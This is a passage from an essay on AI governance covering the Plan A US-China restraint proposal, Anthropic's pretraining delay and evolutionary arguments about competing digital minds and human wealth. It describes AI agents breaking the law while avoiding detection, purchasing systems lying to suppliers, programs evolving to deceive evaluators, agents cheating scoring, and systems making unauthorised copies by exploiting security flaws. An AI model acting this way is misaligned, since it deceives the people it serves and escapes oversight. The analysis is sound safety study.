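The most detailed proposal for joint restraint is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. It is a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. In the story, American and Chinese leaders delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the deal would work between two governments that expect each other to cheat. They would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would then trace existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records would help inspectors find many of the rest. Finally, they would move the chips to licensed sites where each government could audit the other. The AI Futures Project estimates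 that inspectors could account for 98.5 percent of existing chips.

The group estimates that the monitoring equipment, which doesn't exist yet, could be ready in one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox give an initial cost of several billion dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre. The percentage would come to $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site, which its owner could afford. Each government would still regulate its own companies, so the plan needs no world government. China might agree because it shares many of America's fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would be better for it than losing.

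The missing 1.5 percent becomes a bigger problem as algorithms improve. If better algorithms made each chip twice as useful every year, a country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips could do as much with them after about six years as it could with its whole stock at the start. Carlsmith points out that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips. The AI Futures Project thinks a covert programme would still need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, but *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about this and remain quite uncertain.

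Governments also can't settle every dispute with equipment. If an audit finds that some chips used more electricity than their declared work required, somebody has to decide whether the other country made an accounting error or broke the treaty. A government might decide too quickly out of fear, or wait too long because it wants to save the treaty.

A different proposal would reduce what inspectors have to check. Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere want factories to stop making chips that can train new models and make "inference-only" chips instead, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes it as a ten-year pause built into the hardware. Inspectors would still have to deal with the training chips that companies already own.

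Agreements also break down over time. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, and the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Under Plan A, both countries would therefore raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities as fast as they safely can. They would stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment. If the deal collapses, the data centres built under it are to be destroyed so that neither side can race faster than before.

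Even this plan allows a good deal of displacement. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and everyone else lives on a dividend from the state. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AI systems are aligned, they give the systems final control over nuclear weapons, while humans keep running day-to-day policy. The countries refuse to race but still hand over some authority deliberately, though they would have had more than a decade to consider it.

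Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and he thinks the plan would still carry roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Two of the most common objections that Zvi Mowshowitz collects in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* are that America would never do it and that China would never do it.

### Wishes and actions in 2026

Many people already want AI progress to slow down. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polls in which 67 percent of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent say too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if those rules slow development.

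President Trump, however, opposes binding AI regulation and can veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November elections the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted for a strict bill, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that would be hard at today's level of concern, though he expects large majorities for narrower measures such as stronger controls on chip exports.

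Many of the people who build AI want the option to slow down too. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

In September, Dario Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on risks can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building it, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to security, alignment and related work, according to UA.News' *A six-week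 pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the delay.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement. By that standard, six weeks at one company is very little, especially while its rivals continue.

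Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay, either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. The blog's writer believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October investor filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to slow down would want better evidence than the filing.

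Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. If it took six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading American company wait 60 to 90 days, or 12 to 18 months over six generations. The law would do much more than the voluntary rule because the waits would be longer and no American rival could use them to catch up.

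It would not bind China. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to “super intelligence” dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Nautilus notes that both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

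### Whether to stop alone

Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* that if governments won't act, a company that fears superintelligence still should not stop by itself. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that stopping is the only ethical course even if the race continues. He would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, using the term more broadly than the AI Futures Project does. If that fails, he wants a Plan C, in which the companies most concerned about alignment build up a lead, pause together just before superintelligence, and use the lead to make their systems safe. He argues that if the careful companies stop now, none of them will have a lead to use this way.

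In his reply, Mowshowitz accepts that people should prepare for both outcomes and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that people who quit or stop usually damage Plan C, because their warnings also help it. He flatly rejects the excuse that someone else will do a harmful thing if you don't, and thinks anyone who builds something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason.

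Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Alexander gives a really good version of Plan C a better than 90 percent chance of working. Mowshowitz is highly uncertain and respects those who consider it almost hopeless. If Lifland is right about the years needed, America's lead over China is far too short for Plan C.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) to the kind of reasoning that Plan C requires. He thinks it is the same argument as openly nationalist calls for American dominance, namely that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should get there first. He prefers to judge conduct by asking what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Staff at several competing companies could each sincerely believe that their company was the careful one, and if they all followed Plan C, they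 would produce the race that each of them regrets.

Alexander replied that he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this and offers a different comparison. Drug cartels plan to overthrow Mexico's government, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too. In this comparison the government can stop both sides, whereas Ukraine has no such authority to appeal to. Pace's comparison fits American AI companies at home, since Congress could bind them all, but the rivalry between the United States and China is closer to Alexander's examples.

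Stopping also doesn't have to be permanent. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company halt its capabilities work, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others don't follow. Lifland similarly recommends that the United States pause, negotiate hard with China, and resume only if China seems determined to race.

The payoffs in the earlier table show why this matters. If both countries are rushing, each expects 31.5. A country that stops for good gets 63 if its rival follows and 16 if it doesn't, so stopping makes sense only if the chance that the rival follows is above (31.5 − 16)/(63 − 16), or about 33 percent. Suppose instead that the country can resume after a few months if its rival doesn't follow, and that the lost ground lowers its payoff from 31.5 to 28. Then stopping makes sense if that chance is above (31.5 − 28)/(63 −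 28), or 10 percent.

A temporary pause can also persuade a rival to wait when a permanent one would not. The bitter rival described earlier prefers rushing alone, at 50, to waiting together, at 45, so it would rush if the other country stopped for good. But a race between both is worth only 0.45 × 50 = 22.5 to it, so it does better to wait if it knows that the other country would notice it rushing and resume. Irving admits that a conditional pause would be demanding for a company, which would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors were doing and why.

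### What an effective refusal needs

Public opinion alone won't produce a refusal, because the people who would have to stop are a few executives and heads of government. They will stop only if they believe the danger is high, or if voters, courts or foreign governments can make racing do them more harm than good. The US president does not believe the danger is high, though most of the public does.

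Those leaders also need a way to see what their rivals are doing. This is easier with AI than with most technologies that people failed to control, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips from very few suppliers. But companies and governments have yet to build most of the equipment and institutions for checking how those chips are used, and promises about algorithms are much harder to verify than promises about chips.

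A party that holds back must then be able to survive a rival's cheating for long enough to respond. A large reserve of chips would help, as would strong defences of the kind Assadi describes. But the measures that make an agreement enforceable can also be dangerous. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate control over AI in very few hands, and a government able to shut down every data centre would be hard for its citizens to resist.

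Refusing together gets harder with time. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. If better algorithms let a university's computers train a dangerous model, inspectors could no longer watch everyone capable of building one. Growing dependence on AI would also make refusal more disruptive. A government can halt next year's model without closing any factories, but if it waits until AI systems run the factories, the ministries and the army, it may have to shut down much of the country to get the same result.

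## Whether competition would favour minds that crowd humans out

If governments don't act together to restrain AI, companies will keep copying whichever AI systems work best for them, and some systems may one day copy themselves. Which systems become common would then depend less on anyone's plan than on which ones spread fastest. Several writers have used the theory of natural selection to argue that these systems would leave little room for humans.

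### What natural selection requires

Natural selection can act on any population, living or not, with or without genes, that meets three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: its members differ, later members resemble the earlier ones they come from, and some variants leave more successors than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses web browsers as an example. Programmers gave browsers different features, each version kept much of the previous one, and users gradually left Internet Explorer for rivals such as Chrome. Microsoft eventually built Internet Explorer's replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

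The replicator equation describes how the shares of different types change. Let x be a type's share of the population, f the factor by which that type multiplies in one period, and f̄ the average of that factor across the whole population. Then

x(next period) = x(now) × f / f̄

In the replicator equation, a type's share of the population grows whenever it multiplies faster than average, however small the difference. The equation has no term for intelligence, happiness or goodness. But it assumes that successors are copies of their parents, which won't hold for AI systems that design their successors.

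Imagine a population of digital minds in which one in a thousand belongs to an expansion-minded lineage, a line of copies that puts everything it earns into making more copies. This lineage grows by 3 percent a period and all the others by 1 percent. The ratio of expansionists to others starts at 1/999 and rises by a factor of 1.03/1.01 each period, so the expansionists reach half of the population when

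(1/999) × (1.03/1.01)^t = 1, which gives t = ln 999 / ln(1.03/1.01) ≈ 352

| Periods | Expansionists' share | Number of others, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 2.7 times |
| 200 | 4.8% | 7.3 times |
| 300 | 26% | 20 times |
| 352 | 50% | 33 times |
| 400 | 72% | 54 times |
| 500 | 95% | 145 times |

The expansionists remain a small minority for 200 periods, and the others never stop growing. As with Hanson's ems, a smaller initial share only delays the change. If only one mind in a million were an expansionist at first, expansionists would take about 705 periods to reach half, twice as long.

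Faster copying matters much more. If a period is a year, the expansionists need about 350 years to reach half. If minds copy themselves fast enough that a period lasts a month, the expansionists need 29 years, and if it lasts a day, less than one year. A wider gap in growth rates also shortens the time. If the expansionists doubled every period while the others still grew by 1 percent, they would reach half after about ten periods.

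Equalising growth holds the expansionists' share constant. A levy that removed 1.94 percent of their numbers or wealth each period would do this by cutting their growth from 3 percent to 1 percent. Reducing their share would take a higher levy.

### Two ways to lose what people value

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives two objections to trusting evolution because it has gone well so far, which Bostrom calls the Panglossian view. Evolution turned simple cells into creatures with minds and language, and those creatures have gone on to live longer and know more. The first objection is that this progress may have been luck. If life had died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, we would still find ourselves on one of the others, because nobody would be alive on the dead planets to notice. The second is that even a reliable trend can end when the conditions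 behind it change.

Bostrom illustrates the second objection with two scenarios. In the first, uploads compete by outsourcing parts of their own minds. An upload has little reason to know arithmetic, or to make decisions about its personal life, if a specialist module does it better and more cheaply. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, lose out to more efficient rivals. The economy could end up consisting of modules that are brilliant at their tasks but not conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nobody would be left to benefit from the wealth, not because machines would have replaced biological humans.

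In the second scenario, the minds stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. People enjoy jokes, games, music and friendship because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but the same tastes may give no advantage in an economy of uploads.

Play and art might survive as displays, as the peacock's tail does because only a healthy peacock can grow one. Bostrom doubts it. Minds that reproduce by copying have no need to attract mates, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would learn more than from any display, just as lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches. Some displays, such as a toad's croak, also have no value in themselves, and a future mind's displays might be like that.

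He distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". A population may lose its resources and die out, or it may live on in undiminished numbers while its share of total wealth and population shrinks. In the table, the slower lineages are outcompeted only in the second sense. He considers even that a disaster, since the fast growers would use up matter and energy that others could have put to better use. But he doesn't predict either scenario, as he sees no strong reason to think that evolution does or doesn't lead there by default.

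### Why one country could not change the rules

If competition did favour minds that crowd humans out, people could try to keep those lineages from arising. Uploads could check every copy for errors, but this would not stop minds from changing by learning, gaining new abilities and exchanging modules. Bostrom adds that some people alive today would happily make as many copies of themselves as they could, so the dangerous variants already exist.

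He therefore prefers to change what gets rewarded, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep the qualities people value. Without a subsidy, people who value such minds would face a collective action problem in paying for them, since no single contribution would noticeably affect whether such minds exist in the far future.

A single country would have trouble keeping such a policy. Suppose two countries start out equal, but one holds all its lineages to 1 percent growth while the other grows at 3 percent. After 112 periods, the restrained country has only a tenth of their combined population. Its leaders might foresee this and abandon the policy long before then. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single top authority, could control evolution, because it would have no rivals to fall behind. A singleton could be a democratic world government,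 a stable alliance of powers, a superintelligent machine or even a self-enforcing moral code. It could leave most of life alone, but he warns that it could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

The argument gives more reason to think that restrained groups would shrink as a share of the world than that they would die out. A restrained country with a large defensive advantage could hold its territory while the rest of the world outgrew it. Bostrom describes a war for resources in which slower-growing minds survive by joining the winning coalition early, if its members can permanently commit to protecting one another. But he considers this a wasteful and risky way to reach what would in effect be a singleton anyway.

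In *Embracing competitive developments*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene expects the most adaptable minds to fill most of the space that intelligent beings occupy. He recommends that people compete by becoming such minds, starting with whole brain emulation and then cautiously modifying their abilities and even what they find rewarding. But an emulated mind under competitive pressure might edit out the tastes and attachments that made it want to survive as itself.

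### Selfishness without intent

Bostrom leaves open what evolution among digital minds would favour. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that it would favour selfish AI systems. He says natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become the dominant force in AI development as competition weakens people's control over designs.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. A lion that kills another male's cubs isn't wicked, but it leaves more descendants than one that cares for all cubs equally. He also counts many cases in which an AI system automates a task and puts a person out of work. On this definition the pump makers' purchasing software may already be selfish, so "selfish AI" need not be hostile to people.

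His mechanism starts with the limits companies put on their agents. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable, so it tends to earn more and other companies copy it. As months pass without visible mistakes, companies also cut back on supervision. Later, AI systems may run AI development, and many generations could then pass in minutes. One responsible developer can't prevent this, because others will sell less scrupulous agents that outcompete its own.

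The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes this argument more seriously than the one from instrumental convergence. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works as well in computers as in animals. But he denies that AI systems are going through that kind of selection.

### AI systems as domestic animals

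In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich point out that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But people decide which dogs breed, and they often kill dogs that attack humans, which has made many breeds gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection, which covers dogs, to reach a conclusion that follows only for wild animals.

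So far, they argue, AI systems are domesticated. GPT-5's developers decided what to build, test and release; GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself and fighting off rivals. Developers can redesign a system from scratch or borrow ideas from a competitor, whereas animals mostly inherit small changes from their parents.

Boudry and Friederich think that domestication can survive fierce competition. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want to arrive alive and regulators enforce standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's poor security, and the resulting legal settlements helped bankrupt it. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, contrary to predictions that competition between providers would erode its standards.

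They argue that selection follows the wishes of whoever controls reproduction. They don't claim that domesticated means safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might breed lethal AI. Whether this selection protects people in general depends on who those controllers are, what they want and how much they can see.

### When buyers do the breeding

An airline's customers are harmed when its planes crash, but a pump maker whose purchasing system lies to foundries about rival offers isn't harmed by the lies and may never learn of them. If boards compare purchasing systems by the steel prices those systems negotiate, the ones that lie will spread even though no board asked for lies. The software would be fully domesticated but would still evolve against the interests of anyone who wasn't buying it.

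*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models selection of this kind among 512 users of AI assistants, with less successful users imitating more successful ones. Users can tell one another which model they use, what general attitude they gave it and how well it has served them, but not its strategy, because they often don't know it. The analysis is meant to identify where such imitation leads, not how quickly a real population would get there.

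*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) provides some experimental evidence. Each run started with 20 language-model agents that sold answers to arithmetic problems, each with a slightly different version of the same instructions. The agents evolved undesirable traits that nothing in the market directly rewarded. The paper attributes this to correlated traits, which change together because they share an underlying mechanism. A buyer who selects for one trait can therefore get another without wanting it. The experiment can't show how strong this effect would be in a real economy, but it does show that even a very simple market can produce it.

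Laws can change which systems are profitable. If each lie saves a pump maker $1,000 and investigators catch one lie in fifty, a fine above $50,000 per lie caught makes the honest system the better purchase. But if the systems evolve to lie more skilfully and investigators catch only one in a hundred, the fine must exceed $100,000. Detection was easier in aviation because plane crashes are hard to hide.

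### When models help design their successors

Dog breeders choose the parents, and the puppies inherit their traits in the ordinary way. Developers who let AI systems design new ones have less control over what each generation looks like. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a process in which each program designs its own successors, while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. People therefore set f, the fitness term in the replicator equation.

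Since a successor may have little in common with its parent, Harris replaces small random mutations with an endlessly branching tree of designs. Performance need not improve along this tree, because a good program may design bad successors. A program's long-run success depends on the average growth of its whole line of descendants, so a mediocre program that designs excellent successors can beat an excellent one that doesn't. People who judge only current systems may therefore misjudge which line will win.

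If fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that only ever reproduces itself exactly, the population converges on the highest fitness its designs can reach. That is good for people only if fitness corresponds to what they need. Harris shows that if programs gain fitness from misleading the evaluators as well as from real ability, evolution selects for both ability and deception.

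For example, suppose an honest program scores 8 for real usefulness, while another scores 7 for usefulness and 3 for exaggerating its results. If each type's computing power is multiplied every generation in proportion to its total score, the ratio of exaggerators to honest programs rises by a factor of 10/8 each generation. Starting at 1 percent, the exaggerators make up more than half of the population in the 21st generation, although they are less useful.

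Boudry and Friederich object that stories about deceptive AI often assume the selfishness they are meant to explain, since a system must already have selfish motives before it can hide them. The exaggerating programs need no motives. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also argues that what looks like deception in today's chatbots serves no interest of their own, because their spread doesn't depend on whether it works. In Harris's model, a program's spread does depend on whether its deception works. Something similar may already happen on a small scale. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that models with high benchmark scores attract more use, and that developers then derive more new models from them.

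Harris suggests allocating computing power based on performance on well-defined tasks instead of human impressions, with a limit on the reward. That would work better for speed or correct code than for honesty, which is hard to reduce to a task. The scoring would also need protection from the kind of cheating the Hugging Face agents attempted. Harris's model leaves out communication between AI systems, and its programs can't adjust their strategy to what people do.

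AI systems that took full charge of their own development might avoid blind selection. Boudry and Friederich expect that such systems would plan their successors deliberately. This seems plausible, but an AI system would then be the breeder, and the domestication argument gives no reason to think it would select for what people want.

### When systems copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that selection could produce dangerous drives if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. Researchers argued in 2026 about how close AI systems are to doing this.

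In April, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in PNAS that AI may soon be capable of open-ended evolution. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates these with domesticated and feral evolution, and thinks all current AI is domesticated. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws in other computers.

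They also think that breeding can fail. As systems grow more complex, people can test only how they behave, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. That is true, but an AI system with a rare flaw may be running in a million places, so it could do far more harm than a single dog with one.

Copying alone isn't evolution, as Müller and colleagues accept. Runaway copies also need computers, and the owners of those computers will try to delete them. If each copy makes 0.9 further copies on average before somebody removes it, a thousand copies dwindle to less than one after 66 generations. If the average is 1.1, they pass a million after 73 generations. But selection also works in a shrinking population. Variants that hide well lose fewer copies, and a single variant with an average above 1 can grow while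 all the others die out. Defenders therefore have to keep every variant's average below 1, not just the average across all of them.

A figure like this could help with a problem that Rana and Singh (2026) raise in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but too vague for regulators, who need measurable signs that a deployed system has become able to evolve. The abstract of the April paper, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, proposes controlling replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and designing rewards that put deception at a disadvantage.

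Despite their differences, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects people to need domesticated AI systems to hunt down feral ones. He also takes some comfort from biology, where parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and viruses often become milder. The comparison with parasites is reassuring as long as AI systems depend on people for chips and electricity, but systems that no longer needed people would not have this reason to spare them.

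Escaped systems might also seem harmless for a long time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI populations that first evolve under human control, which penalises them for acting on their own behalf, and then evolve without it. The mix of types doesn't change at once when control ends, so the good behaviour people see soon afterwards may differ greatly from the behaviour that selection sustains. The first hundred periods in the earlier table would also have given little warning.

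### What good values cost

AI systems that remained loyal to people could still lose to others if loyalty put them at a disadvantage. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, but it serves what the parents care about. He thinks human labour will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive, but human values might still compete if capable AI systems worked to advance them.

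Some competition, such as an arms race, harms everyone who takes part. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases because all sides would gain from an agreement. He worries more about values that are themselves a handicap. The strategy-stealing assumption, as Paul Christiano called it, is that no such values exist, because a good agent can gather resources exactly as its rivals do and differ only in how it finally uses them. In the worked example, the slower lineages could reinvest everything, grow at 3 percent like the expansionists, and enjoy the proceeds later.

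Carlsmith gives several reasons why this might fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. They may also have to protect fragile humans, or spend resources to keep their own values from drifting. His extreme case is an agent that cares only about growing and consuming. He calls it a "locust", though he came to regret the word. It would burn a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster. An agent that wanted the galaxy for anything else couldn't copy that strategy, and it couldn't bargain with the locust either, because the locust doesn't regard the burning as a waste.

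How much the cost of looking after humans handicaps a lineage depends on whether that cost grows with its wealth. Suppose two lineages each start with 100 units and earn 3 percent a period. One reinvests everything, and the other spends 1 unit a period on its humans. In the long run the second has two-thirds of its rival's wealth, and its share of the total levels off at 40 percent. If it instead spends 1 percent of its wealth each period, the first payment is the same, but it grows by only 2 percent a period and its share falls towards zero. A lineage can therefore compete much more easily if it keeps a fixed number of people safe and comfortable than if it gives them a constant fraction of its wealth. A fixed cost is most dangerous early, while the lineage has little wealth. If the second lineage had to spend 3 units a period from the start, it would never grow.

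These calculations assume that one lineage keeps the same advantage for hundreds of periods. Carlsmith doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. He also thinks a world of power-maximisers might contain more value than people fear, for instance if any sufficiently intelligent mind is conscious. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require strong limits on competition, at least against locust-like agents.

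Such limits frighten him too, because a power able to stop every dangerous lineage might bring tyranny or stagnation. It would resemble Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. Delay would make the limits harder to impose. In the worked example, a government would have to restrain fewer than one mind in a hundred after 100 periods, but seven in ten after 400.

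## Whether outnumbered humans would keep their property, votes and safety

Even if nobody imposes such limits in time and digital minds come to outnumber humans by a hundred to one, humans might still live well. Pensioners are a minority everywhere, and most live safely among younger and stronger people because the law, their savings and their votes protect them. Humans could rely on the same protections only if digital minds obeyed the law, and if human savings still had some value and human votes some influence.

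### One law for robots and retirees

Robin Hanson expects copied minds to take most paid work, but he thinks humans could live on their investments. In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 blog post, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, and she needs the locals to respect her property much more than she needs them to share her tastes. In a passage in Foresight Institute's *Overcoming Bias : Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson adds that robots must use the same law among themselves as they use with humans, so that a robot that took a human's shares would weaken the rule that protects its own.

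Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives a fuller version of this argument. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because owners everywhere would wonder who was next and stop investing. He cites Soviet Russia, which nationalised industry and seized crops between 1918 and 1921, saw its economy collapse, and soon retreated from the policy. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation was not the only cause of the collapse. By the same logic, AI systems with their own savings would have a reason to leave human savings alone, even if humans no longer produced anything.

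The argument holds only if there are many AI systems that own property and can't fully trust one another. Assadi accepts that it fails if a single superintelligence has no rivals, or if AI systems coordinate so well that they can do without property rules. In January 2026 he put the chance of runaway software improvement, which could produce such a superintelligence, at only 5 to 10 percent. AI systems might also agree to protect one another's property but not that of humans. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that they might well do this, because coalitions have often robbed rich but weak groups.

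Assadi replies that most ways of dividing the world never lead to war, and that AI systems which had developed inside mixed organisations would have little reason to unite against humans. In his historical examples, some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948, but Andrew Jackson's government expelled the Cherokees from theirs despite their treaties with the United States. Assadi argues that the expulsion badly hurt Americans because other tribes stopped trusting their offers. But white Americans kept buying and selling land among themselves, so a majority can evidently violate one group's property rights without losing confidence in its own.

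Hanson also points out that farmers did not exterminate all foragers, and industrial societies have not exterminated traditional farmers. One of his readers replied that foragers survived mainly where farmers could not easily reach them or did not want the land. If so, the comparison suggests that some humans would survive, but not that they would keep anything valuable.

Hanson's best reply is that people would make and teach digital minds, so they would not be like arrivals from another continent. The philosopher David Chalmers wanted proof that AI systems, and any systems they created, would always keep benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson thinks it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, by contract, to preserve particular loyalties. A commenter objected that property is a social and political convention. A contract with one's successors protects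 people only if courts enforce it, and the successors may be running the courts by then.

### Eleven times richer, with one percent of the wealth

Humans could also lose their position without anybody breaking the law. Suppose humans own 90 percent of the world's capital, which grows by 5 percent a year, while digital minds own 10 percent, which grows by 20 percent. The two shares are equal when

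0.9 × 1.05^t = 0.1 × 1.20^t, which gives t = ln 9 / ln(1.20/1.05) ≈ 16.5 years

| Years | Human share of capital | Human wealth, compared with the start | Total wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 70% | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 20 | 38% | 2.7 times | 6.2 times |
| 30 | 14% | 4.3 times | 28 times |
| 50 | 1.1% | 11.5 times | 920 times |

After 50 years, humans are more than eleven times richer and own about 1 percent of everything. The elevenfold gain matters most for goods that factories can make in any quantity, such as medicines, clothes and computers, while their share of wealth matters more for things in fixed supply, such as land. If rents rose in line with total wealth, a human tenant with 11.5 times as much money could rent only about an eightieth as much land as before. Humans who already owned land would be much better off. These figures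 are averages, and people who started with no capital would still have none.

The two groups' capital could grow at different rates even if both earned the same return, because people who live on their investments have to spend some of the income. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out an argument that everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone's capital would grow equally fast and the distribution of wealth would barely change. But if both groups earned 20 percent, and humans spent three-quarters of their income while digital minds reinvested all of theirs, human capital would grow by 5 percent and digital capital by 20, as in the table.

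Human owners might also earn lower returns. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an AI researcher who blogs as Beren (2024) compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players, even in many countries that had no violent revolution. Their wealth was in farmland, while the fastest growth came from factories and railways that newcomers built. Modern investors can diversify much more widely, but an index fund holds established companies and misses most start-ups. Some of the best new companies also need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the gains.

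Beren points out that even small losses add up. If 1 percent of the original owners' share passes to newcomers in each economic generation, the owners still have half of it after 69 generations. If they lose half each time, which Beren considers closer to historical experience, they have less than 1 percent after seven. Faster growth makes each generation shorter. The newcomers this time could be AI systems, if the law lets them keep what they earn. If it doesn't, the gains go to whoever owns the AI systems.

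Beren still expects most people to live better than they do now, and the process to take decades or centuries. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also argues that material comfort is not the main worry. If the wealth of American billionaires doubled 16 times, 1 percent of it would be enough to give every person on Earth $500,000. That would take four years in an economy that doubled every three months.

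Humans would find it harder to keep power than to stay comfortable. Beren notes that shareholders already have little control over companies, because managers know more about the business and care more about any one company than investors with stakes in hundreds. If AI systems were the managers, humans might lose control around year 10 in the table, when they still owned 70 percent. By year 50 they could not outvote other shareholders or outspend them on lobbying, and their taxes would be a tiny part of a government's revenue. Their remaining power would come mostly from law and politics.

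### Taxing the owners

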